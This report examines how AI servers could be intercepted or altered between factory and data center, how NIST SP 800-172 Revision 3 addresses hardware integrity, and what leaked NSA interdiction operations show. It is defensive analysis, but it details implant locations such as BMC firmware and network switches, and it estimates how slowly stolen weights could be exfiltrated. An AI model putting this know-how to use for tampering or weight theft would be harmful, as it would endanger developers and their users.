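# Intercepted and implanted hardware: what NIST SP 800-172 requires, what states have done, and whether AI clusters could be protected

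## How equipment can be altered between the factory and the data center

In a hardware supply chain attack, someone alters a device, or swaps one of its parts, before it reaches its users. The buyer then installs equipment that gives the attacker access. Intelligence services have used the method against users of cipher machines, network routers and pagers. *Supply chain attack*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term broadly. It covers any incident in which an adversary exploits weaknesses in the supply network of a product or service, at any point in a system's life, to take or manipulate data, disrupt the system or gain access for later. That network includes logistics services.

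NIST also publishes SP 800-172, a set of enhanced security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information and can expect advanced state hackers to target it. Some of these requirements concern whether hardware is genuine and unaltered. To meet them, an AI developer would have to account for thousands of servers, each of which passes through many companies in several countries before it is installed.

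### The route of an AI server

The American server maker Supermicro offers servers built around Nvidia's HGX B300, a board that carries eight Blackwell-generation graphics processors (GPUs), in its brochure *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*. These GPUs are accelerators, the chips that do the heavy computation of training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the processors but owns no chip factory. *Business*, the part of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 annual filing that describes the company, names outside suppliers for every physical step of production and adds that those suppliers buy most of the raw materials themselves.

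The first step is fabrication, which the Taiwanese company TSMC does in Taiwan or at its plant near Phoenix, Arizona. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication and that the bare chips, called dies, are made about 16 weeks before a finished accelerator ships.

The next step is packaging, which TSMC does in Taiwan even for chips it makes in the United States. It ships all of those chips roughly 7,000 miles to be packaged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. For each accelerator, TSMC mounts two compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slice of silicon that connects them. (In computer security, an interposer is any component between two others that can read or alter what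 passes between them. The packaging interposer fits that definition but is a legitimate part.) The memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron's in Taiwan and Japan. An eight-accelerator server therefore holds 16 compute dies and 64 memory stacks, and until packaging ends, these are in the custody of the chip and memory makers and whoever carries parts between them.

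Packaged processors then go to a contract manufacturer, which solders them onto modules and boards. Nvidia's filing lists Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, along with Wistron and Fabrinet. For the earlier H100 generation, Tom's Hardware's *Foxconn Produces Over Half of Nvidia AI Hardware* reported that Foxconn appeared to be the only maker of the processor modules and made more than half of the eight-processor boards. Some of this work is now done in Fort Worth, Texas, where Wistron (2026) opened a plant in July that builds boards for Nvidia's larger rack-sized systems.

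The accelerator board is only part of a server. An integrator adds a motherboard with ordinary processors, network cards, drives, power supplies and cooling, most of which have their own suppliers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, has listed Foxconn, Quanta, Inventec and Supermicro as makers of the motherboards. The work is concentrated in a few companies. According to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026), Liu said in October that Foxconn had reached its goal of building 40% of the world's AI servers and was aiming for 45% as early as 2027.

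Integration happens in Taiwan, the United States and, increasingly, Mexico. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* put Mexico's share of US server imports at nearly 40% in one recent quarter, with Taiwanese companies running the plants. One of them, Wiwynn, builds servers for American data centers in Ciudad Juárez, according to the Dallas Fed. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146.4% in the 12 months to June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) found that computer servers led the growth. A server bound for Texas may therefore cross two borders after its main boards are made, and customs officers can legally open the crate at each one.

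After leaving the factory, a server passes through several firms that neither built it nor will use it, and each has physical custody for hours or weeks. A forwarder collects the pallets and books a flight or a truck, cargo handlers load and unload them, and a customs broker files the papers. A warehouse run by the integrator, a distributor or a logistics company holds them until the data center has the space and power to take delivery. Governments can also add a stop. Nvidia's filing describes a February 2026 US license for small shipments of its H200 accelerators to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States.

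Handling continues after delivery. Supermicro offers in its brochure to wire and test whole racks before shipping them and to provide service on site afterwards, so the integrator's technicians may open a machine several times, the last time in the data hall. Spare parts follow the same route for as long as the cluster runs.

The developer whose model runs on a server may see very little of the server's path from the factory to the data center. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, integrators and distributors, and many developers rent machines that a cloud company bought. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), NIST's main guide to the subject, connects supply chain risk with buyers' poor view of how suppliers develop, integrate and deploy what they sell.

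### Interdiction, factory tampering and counterfeiting

NIST's *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026), a summary of its work on supply chain risk, classes tampering and counterfeits as adversarial threats, separate from accidents such as poor quality. Buyers deciding what to check also need to distinguish tampering by where it happens. Interdiction means diverting equipment in transit, altering it and sending it on. Factory tampering means altering a product during design or manufacture. A counterfeit is a part that a seller passes off as something it is not, usually for profit.

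| | Who acts | When | What the buyer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | An intelligence service, perhaps with a carrier's or customs service's help | After the product leaves the factory and before delivery | A delay or detour in the tracking record, disturbed seals, a unit that differs from others in the same order |
| Factory tampering | An insider, a supplier under pressure, or a state that controls the maker | During design, fabrication, packaging or assembly | Very little: box, seals and label are all genuine |
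| Counterfeiting | A dishonest dealer or recycler | When someone buys parts, often for repairs or during a shortage | A low price, odd markings, a serial number the maker does not recognize, early failures |

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, or DCSA (2021), has listed possible signs of supply chain exploitation, and they help buyers detect some kinds more than others. Shipping containers with signs of tampering point toward interdiction. Cheap offers of rare or obsolete parts point toward counterfeits, as do dealers who promise large orders quickly. Promises of quick delivery are a useful sign for accelerators. Nvidia reports in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that it has waited more than 12 months for some supplies, so a buyer has reason to question an unfamiliar dealer who offers several hundred units within a week. DCSA's only examples for factory tampering are a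 device that does something outside its design and a single lot that shares an unusual fault. Both tend to appear after installation, if at all.

Interception also allows more precise targeting than tampering at the factory. An intercepted shipment is addressed to the victim, so the attacker can alter only a few machines. Someone inside a factory reaches more customers, which raises the odds that one of them finds the change. The difference is smaller for large AI orders, because contract manufacturers build them to one customer's specification, and a factory worker may know who that customer is.

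A buyer can compare machines from the same order, and any differences may expose interdiction. If a factory altered the whole order, though, the machines will all match, so this comparison won't reveal the change. The buyer then needs a reference sample, a unit known to be clean, from somewhere the attacker did not reach.

Authenticity checks, which test whether a part is what its label says and comes from the maker it names, work best against counterfeits. They can fail completely against factory tampering, because the altered part really does come from that maker. Provenance, the record of where a component came from, who held it and what was changed, is more useful against interdiction, as long as someone updated the record at every handover and the attacker could not edit it.

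A counterfeit part can carry an implant, which is hardware or firmware added to a device to get covert access. The *Supply Chain Attack Framework* from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, describes adversaries who insert malicious software and counterfeit components during design and along the supply chain to gain control of a system later. Most counterfeiters only want money, and the usual harm is a part that performs badly or fails early.

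### Where an implant can sit

The first way to alter equipment is to change its firmware, the software that a maker stores in a device's own chips and that runs before or beneath the operating system. A server has firmware in its motherboard, network cards, drives and accelerators. An implant there controls whatever its host device controls, and it survives when the owner wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. The board looks normal because its physical parts are unchanged. Finding the change requires integrity verification, which here means comparing the installed firmware with the maker's official copy. The comparison is only as reliable as the method of reading the firmware, because a compromised device can return a clean copy.

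Speaking about malware that enters at the chip level, Lawrence Reinert, a researcher at the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommended that companies require secure boot, a start-up check that blocks firmware or software without a valid signature. Supply Chain Dive, which reported his remarks, noted that some machines have it switched off. Secure boot can stop altered code from running, but it doesn't protect against a circuit that was flawed when it was made.

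The most useful firmware for an attacker to alter is probably that of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own processor, memory and network connection. It stays on whenever the server has power, even when the main system is off. Operators need it to manage thousands of machines remotely. They can use it to restart a server, watch its screen, install an operating system and update other firmware, and an intruder who controls it can do the same. Security software on the main system generally can't see what the BMC is doing. The BMCs in a cluster usually share a management network, so one compromised controller may offer a path to others.

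A second method is to add a part to a board or cable. The part's access depends on which connection it touches. On the line between a BMC and its memory chip, it might change instructions as they pass, while on a network cable it might copy traffic. A check of the stored firmware can miss such a part because the stored copy is unaltered. Because the implant is a physical object, a patient inspector with photographs, X-ray images and a reference sample might find it. Inspection is difficult at scale, however, because a server board carries thousands of components, makers substitute equivalent parts during normal production, and a large buyer receives servers by the truckload.

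A hidden change to the chip's own circuit would be the deepest implant. It could reach anything the chip processes, and no software update would remove it. It would also be the hardest to find, because an accelerator contains billions of transistors and an inspector usually has to destroy a chip to examine all its layers, which yields a result for that chip only. But it would be difficult to carry out. The attacker would have to make the change through the design files, the fabrication plant or the packaging line, and Epoch's timeline puts fabrication about four months before shipment, when it may be unclear whose server the chip will end up in. An attacker who can achieve the same goal with altered firmware does not need to alter the chip.

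Network switches are also worth altering. A switch passes data between all the machines attached to it, so an implant in one can observe many servers, and perhaps let an outsider through a boundary that the switch was meant to enforce. Owners seldom run security software on switches and may leave them untouched for years. The NSA chose network equipment for its interceptions. Switches in an AI cluster carry even more data than usual. Nvidia describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs connected to work as one giant computer, which requires them to exchange intermediate results constantly. Operators often leave this internal traffic unencrypted for speed.

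### Why model weights would justify the effort

A developer's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training can cost enormous sums in chips, electricity and staff time, but a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary drive. Whoever copies the file can run the model without paying for the training, study it for weaknesses, and retrain it to remove the developer's limits on dangerous requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. Encryption protects the file on disk, but an accelerator has to compute with the unencrypted weights, which makes the hardware a natural target. A server that runs a finished model for customers may hold the complete set. An implant could send the weights out slowly. At one megabit per second, less than a video call uses, a terabyte takes about three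 months. It could also skip the weights and collect the passwords or keys that unlock them. A remote break-in is cheaper and doesn't require an agent to get near the cargo, so a state would have most reason to tamper with hardware when the developer's network defenses were good enough to keep it out.

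## What SP 800-172 asks about hardware

SP 800-172 supplements SP 800-171, the NIST standard that sets basic security requirements for contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect, such as technical drawings of a military aircraft part. Most CUI needs only the protection in SP 800-171. SP 800-172 adds requirements for CUI that relates to a critical government program or an especially valuable system, because skilled state hackers are more likely to target it.

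### Whom the standard covers

NIST calls such an attacker an advanced persistent threat, or APT. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), the public draft of the current edition, defines an APT as an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities for attack by cyber, physical and deceptive means. The adversary pursues its goals over a long period, tries to avoid detection and adapts when defenders resist. The definition covers an intelligence service that opens crates in a warehouse as well as one that breaks in over the internet.

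Federal agencies decide who has to follow the standard. NIST released the final edition, Revision 3 of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), on May 13, 2026. Its requirements apply only when an agency selects and requires them, and agencies are not expected to select them all. The agency writes its selection into a contract, grant or other agreement. It also decides which programs are critical and what kinds of attack justify the extra requirements, because NIST gives no guidance on either.

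SP 800-172 would therefore bind an AI developer if it handled CUI for a federal agency and the agency's contract imposed the requirements. Having valuable model weights would not be enough to make the publication binding. NIST also lets organizations outside government use it voluntarily, and a developer that did so would choose which requirements to follow.

An agency can limit the requirements to components that handle the CUI, components that protect those, and components that offer a direct path for attacking them. Servers, network equipment and firmware count as components. A contractor can also narrow the scope by isolating the relevant machines in a separate part of its network. In an AI cluster, the management network that links the BMCs would probably count as a direct path, so a contractor would have trouble excluding it from the requirements.

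### Revision 3 and its blanks

NIST published the original SP 800-172 in February 2021. It released a draft of Revision 3 on September 29, 2025, and accepted comments until January 16, 2026. There was no Revision 1 or 2, because NIST skipped ahead to match the numbering of SP 800-171. The law firm Wiley counts 80 new requirements, 12 withdrawn ones and 12 with significant changes in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). The new requirements include a family on supply chain risk, which the 2021 edition did not have.

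The Secure Controls Framework, a catalog that maps security standards onto one another, reproduces the final edition's requirements. All five supply chain requirements and the firmware integrity requirements have the same numbers and wording there as in the draft. The system integrity family gained one requirement after the draft, on detecting intruders on wireless networks.

Many of the requirements contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. An organization fills in some with its own text, such as a list of equipment to inspect, and others by selecting one or more options from a menu. NIST leaves them all blank. An agency or a group of agencies can fill them in, and if they don't, the contractor must. The chosen values then become part of the requirement.

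The blanks are meant to give flexibility, since a shipyard and a university laboratory have different things to protect. But a contractor that fills in its own blanks also decides how hard its assessment will be. Each requirement comes with a discussion that explains terms, gives examples, and is often more specific than the requirement itself. Ross and Pillitteri describe these discussions as informative only, so a contractor can ignore the examples and still comply.

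### The requirements that bear on hardware

Each requirement in SP 800-172 comes from a control in SP 800-53, NIST's larger catalog of security and privacy controls for federal systems. The table lists the requirements that bear most directly on whether equipment is genuine and unaltered. Those with numbers starting with 03.17 are in the supply chain family, and those starting with 03.14 are in the system integrity family.

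| Requirement | What the contractor must do | What the blanks leave open | Source in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03.17.01E Notification agreements | Agree with companies in the supply chain on what they will report | Whether they report compromises, audit results or something else | SR-8 |
| 03.17.02E Inspection | Inspect equipment to detect tampering | Which equipment, and when | SR-10 |
| 03.17.03E Component authenticity | Keep counterfeits out and report any it finds | Who receives the reports | SR-11 |
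| 03.17.04E Provenance | Document, monitor and maintain valid provenance | Which systems, components and CUI | SR-4 |
| 03.17.05E Pedigree | Validate what critical products contain and where they came from | Which safeguards and what analysis | SR-4(4) |
| 03.14.01E Integrity | Use tools to detect unauthorized changes, and act on them | Which software, firmware and information, and what action | SI-7 |
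| 03.14.08E Integrity checks | Check software, firmware and information | What to check, and when | SI-7(1) |
| 03.14.10E Boot firmware | Protect the firmware that starts a machine | Which components, and by what mechanisms | SI-7(10) |

#### Notification agreements

The options in 03.17.01E are notice of supply chain compromises, the results of assessments or audits, and a blank for other information. A contractor needs to select only one, so it could comply by collecting audit reports, without any agreement that a supplier will report a compromise.

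Even a complete agreement helps only when the supplier knows about the problem. A server maker usually can't tell that someone opened a crate after it left the factory, and a supplier working with the attacker has no reason to report anything. The agreements are more useful when one customer finds a problem such as altered firmware and tells the maker. The maker would have to warn its other customers that have agreements, who could then check their own machines.

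The requirement also does not specify how far down the supply chain the agreements should reach. A developer that rents servers could sign an agreement with its cloud provider. The developer would then depend on the provider to have one with the integrator, and on the integrator to have one with the companies that make the boards.

#### Inspection

Of the five supply chain requirements, only 03.17.02E mentions tampering in its own text. It requires the contractor to inspect equipment at random, on a schedule or when certain signs appear. Ross and Pillitteri suggest signs such as a change in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. Their discussion covers both physical and logical tampering, so a contractor that follows it would check firmware as well as the case and the boards.

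SP 800-172 also says that inspection applies to equipment that has left areas the organization controls. The obvious case is an employee's laptop that comes back from a high-risk country. The source control has the same language, as copied in myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*. New servers fit this wording awkwardly because they have never been under the buyer's control. Some of the suggested signs, such as a new factory location, make sense only for deliveries, so NIST probably meant to include them. An agency can make this clear by naming new deliveries in the blank for equipment.

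The bigger problem is that no blank covers the inspection method. One contractor might open every server and compare its boards with a reference sample, while another looks only at the outside of the box. The text sets no minimum for the inspector's skill or the time spent, and it does not define a clean result.

#### Component authenticity

Despite its broader title, 03.17.03E covers only counterfeits. It requires the contractor to have a policy and procedures for detecting counterfeit components and keeping them out of the system. CSF Tools' *SR-11*, a copy of the source control, has the same scope.

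A server that someone intercepted and altered is still genuine, so it would pass a check with the maker. Ross and Pillitteri write that anti-counterfeiting policies support tamper resistance and give some protection against malicious code. The policies do this when the attacker puts the code in a fake part, such as an imitation network card with altered firmware, but they help less when the attacker alters genuine hardware.

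The reporting rule also lets a contractor choose to report counterfeits to outside bodies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to its own staff, or to the source of the part. A contractor that chose only the source could report a fake card to the dealer who sold it and tell nobody else. If the dealer knew the card was fake, the report would only warn them.

#### Provenance

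For 03.17.04E, SP 800-172 includes a component's development and location in its provenance, and the record may also include the people and processes that handled it. SP 800-172 says the record should support non-repudiation, meaning that someone who made an entry cannot later deny making it.

What goes in the blank for systems and components determines how much work this is. A contractor could keep one record for each server or track the parts inside, down to each memory stack. Keeping one record for each server takes much less work but won't reveal that a repair shop replaced one accelerator module with another.

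The record can expose interdiction only if it shows the time and place of every handover. The forwarders, cargo handlers and customs brokers have that information, and the contractor will not get it unless its contracts with them require it. The requirement calls for "valid" provenance but does not define a test of validity, so the contractor has to decide whether to accept a supplier's record or confirm it with each carrier.

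#### Pedigree

The most demanding of the five requirements is 03.17.05E, which concerns pedigree, meaning a component's provenance together with a validated account of what is inside it. The contractor has to validate both the provenance and the contents of "critical or mission-essential" technologies, products and services.

Ross and Pillitteri suggest several kinds of evidence, including the manufacturer's declaration of a machine's serial numbers and hardware parts, and firmware hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if the firmware changes. They specify that these measurements should be tightly bound to the hardware, so that nobody can attach a clean machine's fingerprints to an altered one.

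This evidence could expose much of the tampering that happens in transit. If an attacker swapped a network card, the new card's serial number would not match the maker's list. If the attacker changed the firmware, its hash would differ from the maker's value. An automatic inventory would miss an added part that does not identify itself to the server, so someone would have to look at the board to find it.

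Pedigree is weaker against factory tampering, since most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. If the product was altered before the manufacturer recorded its list and hashes, the records would describe the altered product and the comparison would succeed. For microelectronics, Ross and Pillitteri include the material composition of components in the pedigree, which would need a laboratory to check independently. But the requirement does not specify the analysis, so a contractor might send samples to a laboratory or might define the analysis as a review of the supplier's certificate.

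### Firmware integrity and roots of trust

The three firmware requirements in the table overlap. 03.14.01E calls for tools that detect unauthorized changes, 03.14.08E covers when to run the checks, and 03.14.10E is meant to prevent unauthorized changes to boot firmware. A contractor would meet 03.14.08E by checking at startup and after every hardware installation, two examples from Ross and Pillitteri that suit new servers. For boot firmware, they suggest verifying each update before applying it and blocking unauthorized processes from changing the firmware.

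If a contractor checks for unauthorized changes by comparing each server with a record of its state on arrival, the checks will find changes made after delivery. But if an attacker altered the firmware in transit, the record would include the altered firmware, and later checks would not detect it. The manufacturer's own values are a better reference, but the text of 03.14.01E and 03.14.08E does not require a contractor to use them.

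The contractor also chooses which firmware to check. Ross and Pillitteri give two examples that run when the main processor starts, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) and the Basic Input/Output System (BIOS), but do not mention the firmware of BMCs, network cards or accelerators. A contractor could follow their examples and leave the BMC unchecked, even though it can control the whole server.

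The 2021 edition was more specific about one method. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.14.1e*, a compliance site's copy, contractors must use "root of trust mechanisms or cryptographic signatures" to check that their critical and essential software is unaltered. A root of trust is the small part of a device that its owner trusts without checking and that checks everything else. In a common design, the first startup code is stored in a chip that nobody can rewrite, and it runs the next piece of firmware only if that firmware has a valid signature.

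Revision 3 mentions roots of trust only in the discussion of requirement 03.14.01E, where the examples include secure boot and trusted platform modules (security chips that store measurements and keys). A contractor can therefore meet the requirement with an ordinary program that runs on the operating system and compares files. Altered firmware could give such a program false readings.

The change is smaller than it looks, though, because the word "or" in the 2021 text already let a contractor use signatures without a root of trust. Revision 3 also has a separate requirement, 03.14.09E, for cryptographic mechanisms that detect unauthorized changes, and it has no blanks that an agency could fill in weakly. An agency can still require hardware roots of trust, but only if it selects 03.14.10E and knows to write them into the blank for mechanisms.

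### What Revision 3 leaves out

The 2021 edition had one requirement that directly covered hardware. Under 3.14.7e, a contractor had to verify the correctness of critical software, firmware and hardware components using organization-defined methods. Correctness means that a component does what its design specifies. A contractor could hardly show this for a modern accelerator, but it could test simpler parts or ask the maker for evidence.

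Revision 3 withdraws 3.14.7e, and Ross and Pillitteri list five requirements that now address its subject. The integrity checks and the boot firmware protection cover firmware but not circuits. Requirement 03.14.14E protects memory against unauthorized code. The other two are the anti-counterfeit requirement and 03.16.01 in SP 800-171, which is about applying security engineering principles to systems. A contractor could meet all five without testing whether a genuine chip or board had an extra function. The pedigree requirement is closer to 3.14.7e because it deals with what a product contains, but it isn't on the list.

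Revision 3 also omits two SP 800-53 controls that deal with altered hardware. SR-9, on tamper resistance and detection, calls for a tamper protection program, which could include sealed cases, tamper-evident packaging and parts that stop working when someone opens them. SR-4(3) requires the buyer to check that a component it receives is genuine and unaltered. The supply chain family in the final edition ends at 03.17.05E, and the Secure Controls Framework traces none of its requirements to SR-9 or SR-4(3).

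NIST may have left out SR-9 because of how it sorts its controls. It groups them into low, moderate and high baselines according to the harm that a failure would cause, and it rates CUI as at least moderate. NIST Mapper's *Inspection of Systems or Components (SR-10)*, an independent guide to the catalog, places SR-9 in the high baseline only and SR-10 in all three. But this cannot be the whole reason, because Ross and Pillitteri added provenance and pedigree, which were also not among the moderate controls that SP 800-171 had left out.

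The loss of SR-4(3) probably matters more for servers in transit. A contractor can satisfy 03.17.02E with an inspection that finds no tampering, but SR-4(3) requires the contractor to show that the equipment is genuine and unaltered, which takes something to compare it with. SR-4(3) also leaves the means of validation blank, so a contractor could choose a weak one. But inspecting one server out of many would not be enough, because the control applies to the equipment that the organization receives. An agency that wants either control can still write it into a contract separately.

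### What an assessor examines

NIST publishes a companion guide, SP 800-172A, for checking whether a contractor meets the requirements. The version for Revision 3 is *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). NIST derived the guide's procedures from those that federal assessors already use for SP 800-53.

The procedures break each requirement into statements that an assessor marks as met or not met. For 03.17.02E, the assessor would first check that someone has filled in the blanks, and then that the contractor inspects the listed equipment at the chosen times. Assessors can examine documents, interview staff and test a process or mechanism. For inspection, they might read the supply chain plan and past inspection reports, ask receiving staff what they look for, and watch them inspect a server. They assess the contractor's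 process, so a good result is not evidence that the servers have not been tampered with.

NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for CUI*, the guide to the 2021 edition, lets the customer agency set the depth and coverage of an assessment, from a review of a few documents to detailed tests across many machines. An assessment can be undemanding because the agency chose little rigor or because of how someone had already filled in the requirements' blanks.

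The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's certification for contractors, is the main program that enforces parts of SP 800-172. Its top level, Level 3, still uses the 2021 edition. According to Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, a contractor must first reach Level 2, then implement 24 requirements from that edition and pass an assessment by the government's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center. As of mid-May 2026, the department had not adopted Revision 3 and planned to update CMMC through further rulemaking.

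The 24 include 3.14.1e, which can be met with either roots of trust or signatures, and two requirements on assessing supply chain risk and planning for it. They do not include 3.14.7e, which covers hardware correctness. A contractor can therefore hold the department's highest certification without being specifically required to inspect its servers for tampering or validate their pedigree. Agencies can impose the Revision 3 requirements through individual contracts before CMMC changes.

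### Two ways to fill in the inspection requirement

Suppose a contractor expects a shipment of 512 servers, each with eight accelerators, and its agency has selected requirement 03.17.02E but left its blanks unfilled. The contractor has to decide which equipment to inspect and when, and write an inspection procedure, which the requirement does not specify. The table shows a weak and a strict version.

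| | Weak version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Server cases | Every server, switch and spare part, including BMCs, network cards and accelerator boards |
| When | At random | On delivery, every 12 months and at random in between |
| Signs that trigger an extra inspection | None | A gap in the tracking record, a damaged or replaced seal, a new factory or carrier, or a firmware reading that differs from the maker's |
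| Procedure | A technician looks at the case of one server and compares its serial number with the packing list | Inspectors open each server, compare its boards with a reference sample, and compare its firmware with values from the maker |
| Record | One signed checklist | Photographs, firmware readings and a result for every unit |

Both versions fill in the blanks and choose from the listed options, and in both the contractor can show an assessor a policy, a procedure and matching records. The assessor's best argument for rejecting the weak version is that a glance at one case is not an inspection "to detect tampering." But the requirement sets no minimum number of servers and no inspection method, so the contractor has a reasonable defense. The discussion of physical and logical tampering would support the assessor, but it isn't binding.

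If an intelligence service had diverted one pallet and altered its servers, the technician following the weak version would probably pick a server from another pallet. Even with an altered one, the technician would see the right serial number on a genuine case and sign the checklist. Under the strict version, inspectors would open every altered machine and have a fair chance of noticing an added part or changed firmware.

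The strict version also has limits. If the reference sample came from the same pallet, it might have the same alteration. Comparing boards by eye will not reveal a change inside a chip. Assuming two hours per server for illustration, one inspector would need about 1,000 hours, or six months, to check 512 servers, while the accelerators sat idle. A contractor under pressure to start using them has a strong incentive to choose something closer to the weak version.

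An agency can prevent this by filling in the blanks itself before it signs the contract. It would also have to specify the procedure, because a technician could follow a strict list of equipment and dates and still spend only 30 seconds on each server. NIST allows agencies to put implementation guidance in their contracts alongside the requirements. The contracting staff would need to know what an altered server looks like, or have someone to ask.

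## The NSA's interception of network equipment in transit

The NSA, which collects foreign communications for the US government, has intercepted network equipment on its way to buyers, altered it and sent it on. The main evidence is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, an article that the head of the agency's Access and Target Development department wrote for an internal newsletter in June 2010. (SIGINT is signals intelligence, the collection of communications and other electronic signals.) Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in his 2014 book *No Place to Hide*.

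### What the newsletter describes

The article sets out the operation in five steps:

1. Someone intercepts a shipment of servers, routers or other network devices on its way to a target.
2. The shipment goes to a secret location.
3. Staff of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit at the time, install a beacon in the devices.
4. They repackage the devices.
5. They put the devices back in transit to the original destination.

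A beacon is an implant that contacts its operator over the network, so the operator can explore whatever the device is connected to. The article doesn't specify whether these beacons were added parts or altered firmware.

Two photographs accompany the text, one of people carefully opening a package and the other of a "load station" that installs a beacon. CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015) noted that one box has the name of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, on its side. Hesseldahl's *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (2014) cautioned that nobody had independently verified the photographs.

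The author credits other US intelligence agencies with support but does not explain who stopped the shipments or how. A 2012 classification guide published by The Intercept (2014) partly answers this. It covers a group of NSA field personnel who work with the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and whose tasks include "supply chain-enabling" operations. The group had a presence in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, which all have large makers of telecommunications equipment. The guide does not describe the group's work there, so its members may have diverted shipments or only gathered information about orders.

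Some accounts of the newsletter article go further than its text. Greenwald (2014), in *how the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers*, wrote that the agency routinely intercepts devices exported from the United States and repackages them with a factory seal. The newsletter article mentions neither American exports nor seals and gives no frequency. A buyer who checked seals might therefore have had a better chance of detecting tampering than Greenwald's version suggests, but the newsletter article does not describe the packing.

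The author calls these interceptions "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they place access points in advance inside networks that are hard to reach. The author gives no figures and was writing for colleagues about the unit's own work. The claim is good evidence that the NSA valued the method, but it doesn't show how often an altered device worked. A 2007 NSA presentation on TAO, quoted in The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, is consistent with the claim. It attributes some of the US spy agencies' most significant successes to hacking software and firmware, whether over a network or by physical interdiction.

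### The device in Syria's backbone

The article's one example is a beacon that contacted the NSA's covert infrastructure several months after an interdiction. Greenwald's version left out the target. The German news magazine Der Spiegel published a fuller text in January 2015, in which the NSA author identifies the target as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state-run telephone company.

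The NSA knew that the company would use the devices in its internet backbone, the main lines that carry a country's traffic. Once the beacon made contact, the agency explored the surrounding network and found that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone. The NSA could then automatically collect call records showing who had called whom and where the callers were. It also gained access to the records of other mobile networks in the region and to a switch from which it could get the content of calls.

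The author doesn't explain why several months passed. The device may have sat in a warehouse, or it may have needed a connection that the company set up later. A buyer who watched the new equipment for unusual traffic during its first few weeks would have seen nothing from this beacon and might have stopped watching.

The case also bears on which equipment a contractor should list for inspection. The NSA got far more from the device than it expected because of where the device was in the network. A contractor that listed only the servers storing its most sensitive files could leave out the router that carries traffic between them.

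The text does not name the maker of the Syrian device. The box in the photograph does not establish who made the device, because nothing in the article connects the photographs with the Syrian shipment.

### An order from a vendor in China

The Intercept's *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13* (2019) reproduces a slide from an April 2013 NSA program review about a different operation. The target was a classified internet telephone network that its owner kept separate from other networks. NSA analysts found detailed plans for the network, identified an order of equipment for it and traced the order to a vendor in China. They worked with TAO to get into the computers of key support staff. A team from the NSA and a partner agency then intercepted the shipment overseas.

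For a buyer, the slide's most useful detail is that the analysts supplied the partner agency with documents from computers that the NSA had already broken into. The slide describes these documents as critical to duplicating the original packing, so an inspector who compared the delivery with the packing list would have been using information that the attacker also had.

In this interdiction, the analysts knew who was buying what, and from whom, before anyone touched the shipment. Buyers who want to prevent interdiction therefore have to protect their purchasing records and the email of the staff who place orders. The operation also shows that buying from a Chinese company does not keep equipment out of the NSA's reach.

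### The implant catalog

In December 2013, before either of these operations became public, Der Spiegel reported on a 50-page NSA document that resembled a mail-order catalog. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) described it as a list of tools that NSA staff could order from a division called ANT, at prices from $0 to $250,000.

The tools covered corporate routers and firewalls, servers, personal computers, hard drives, mobile phones, and accessories such as monitor cables. Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* listed Cisco, Dell, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and the Chinese company Huawei among the makers of the targeted products. Appelbaum and colleagues found no sign in the documents that the companies had helped the NSA or known about the tools.

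ANT's developers preferred to put malicious code in the BIOS, a computer's startup firmware. Agents could install many of ANT's tools over the internet, but others required intercepting the equipment in transit. So an attacker who opens a box may only want to change the equipment's firmware.

The catalog is a list of capabilities, which is weaker evidence than a record of operations, but one entry, for Juniper firewalls, includes a note that the NSA had used the tool on many targets. According to Der Spiegel's *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, the catalog was out of date, with many items from 2008, and the pages its reporters saw were very likely incomplete.

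Later discoveries partly support Der Spiegel's 2013 reporting on the NSA's catalog of hacking tools. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky Lab reported finding malicious hard drive firmware from a hacking operation it called the Equation Group, which many researchers link to the NSA. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted files it claimed came from the Equation Group. Cisco confirmed that the files included code for attacking two of its firewall lines, ASA and PIX. It had investigated the same two lines in 2013 because of Der Spiegel's reporting. Neither discovery shows that the NSA delivered these tools by interdiction.

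### How far the evidence goes

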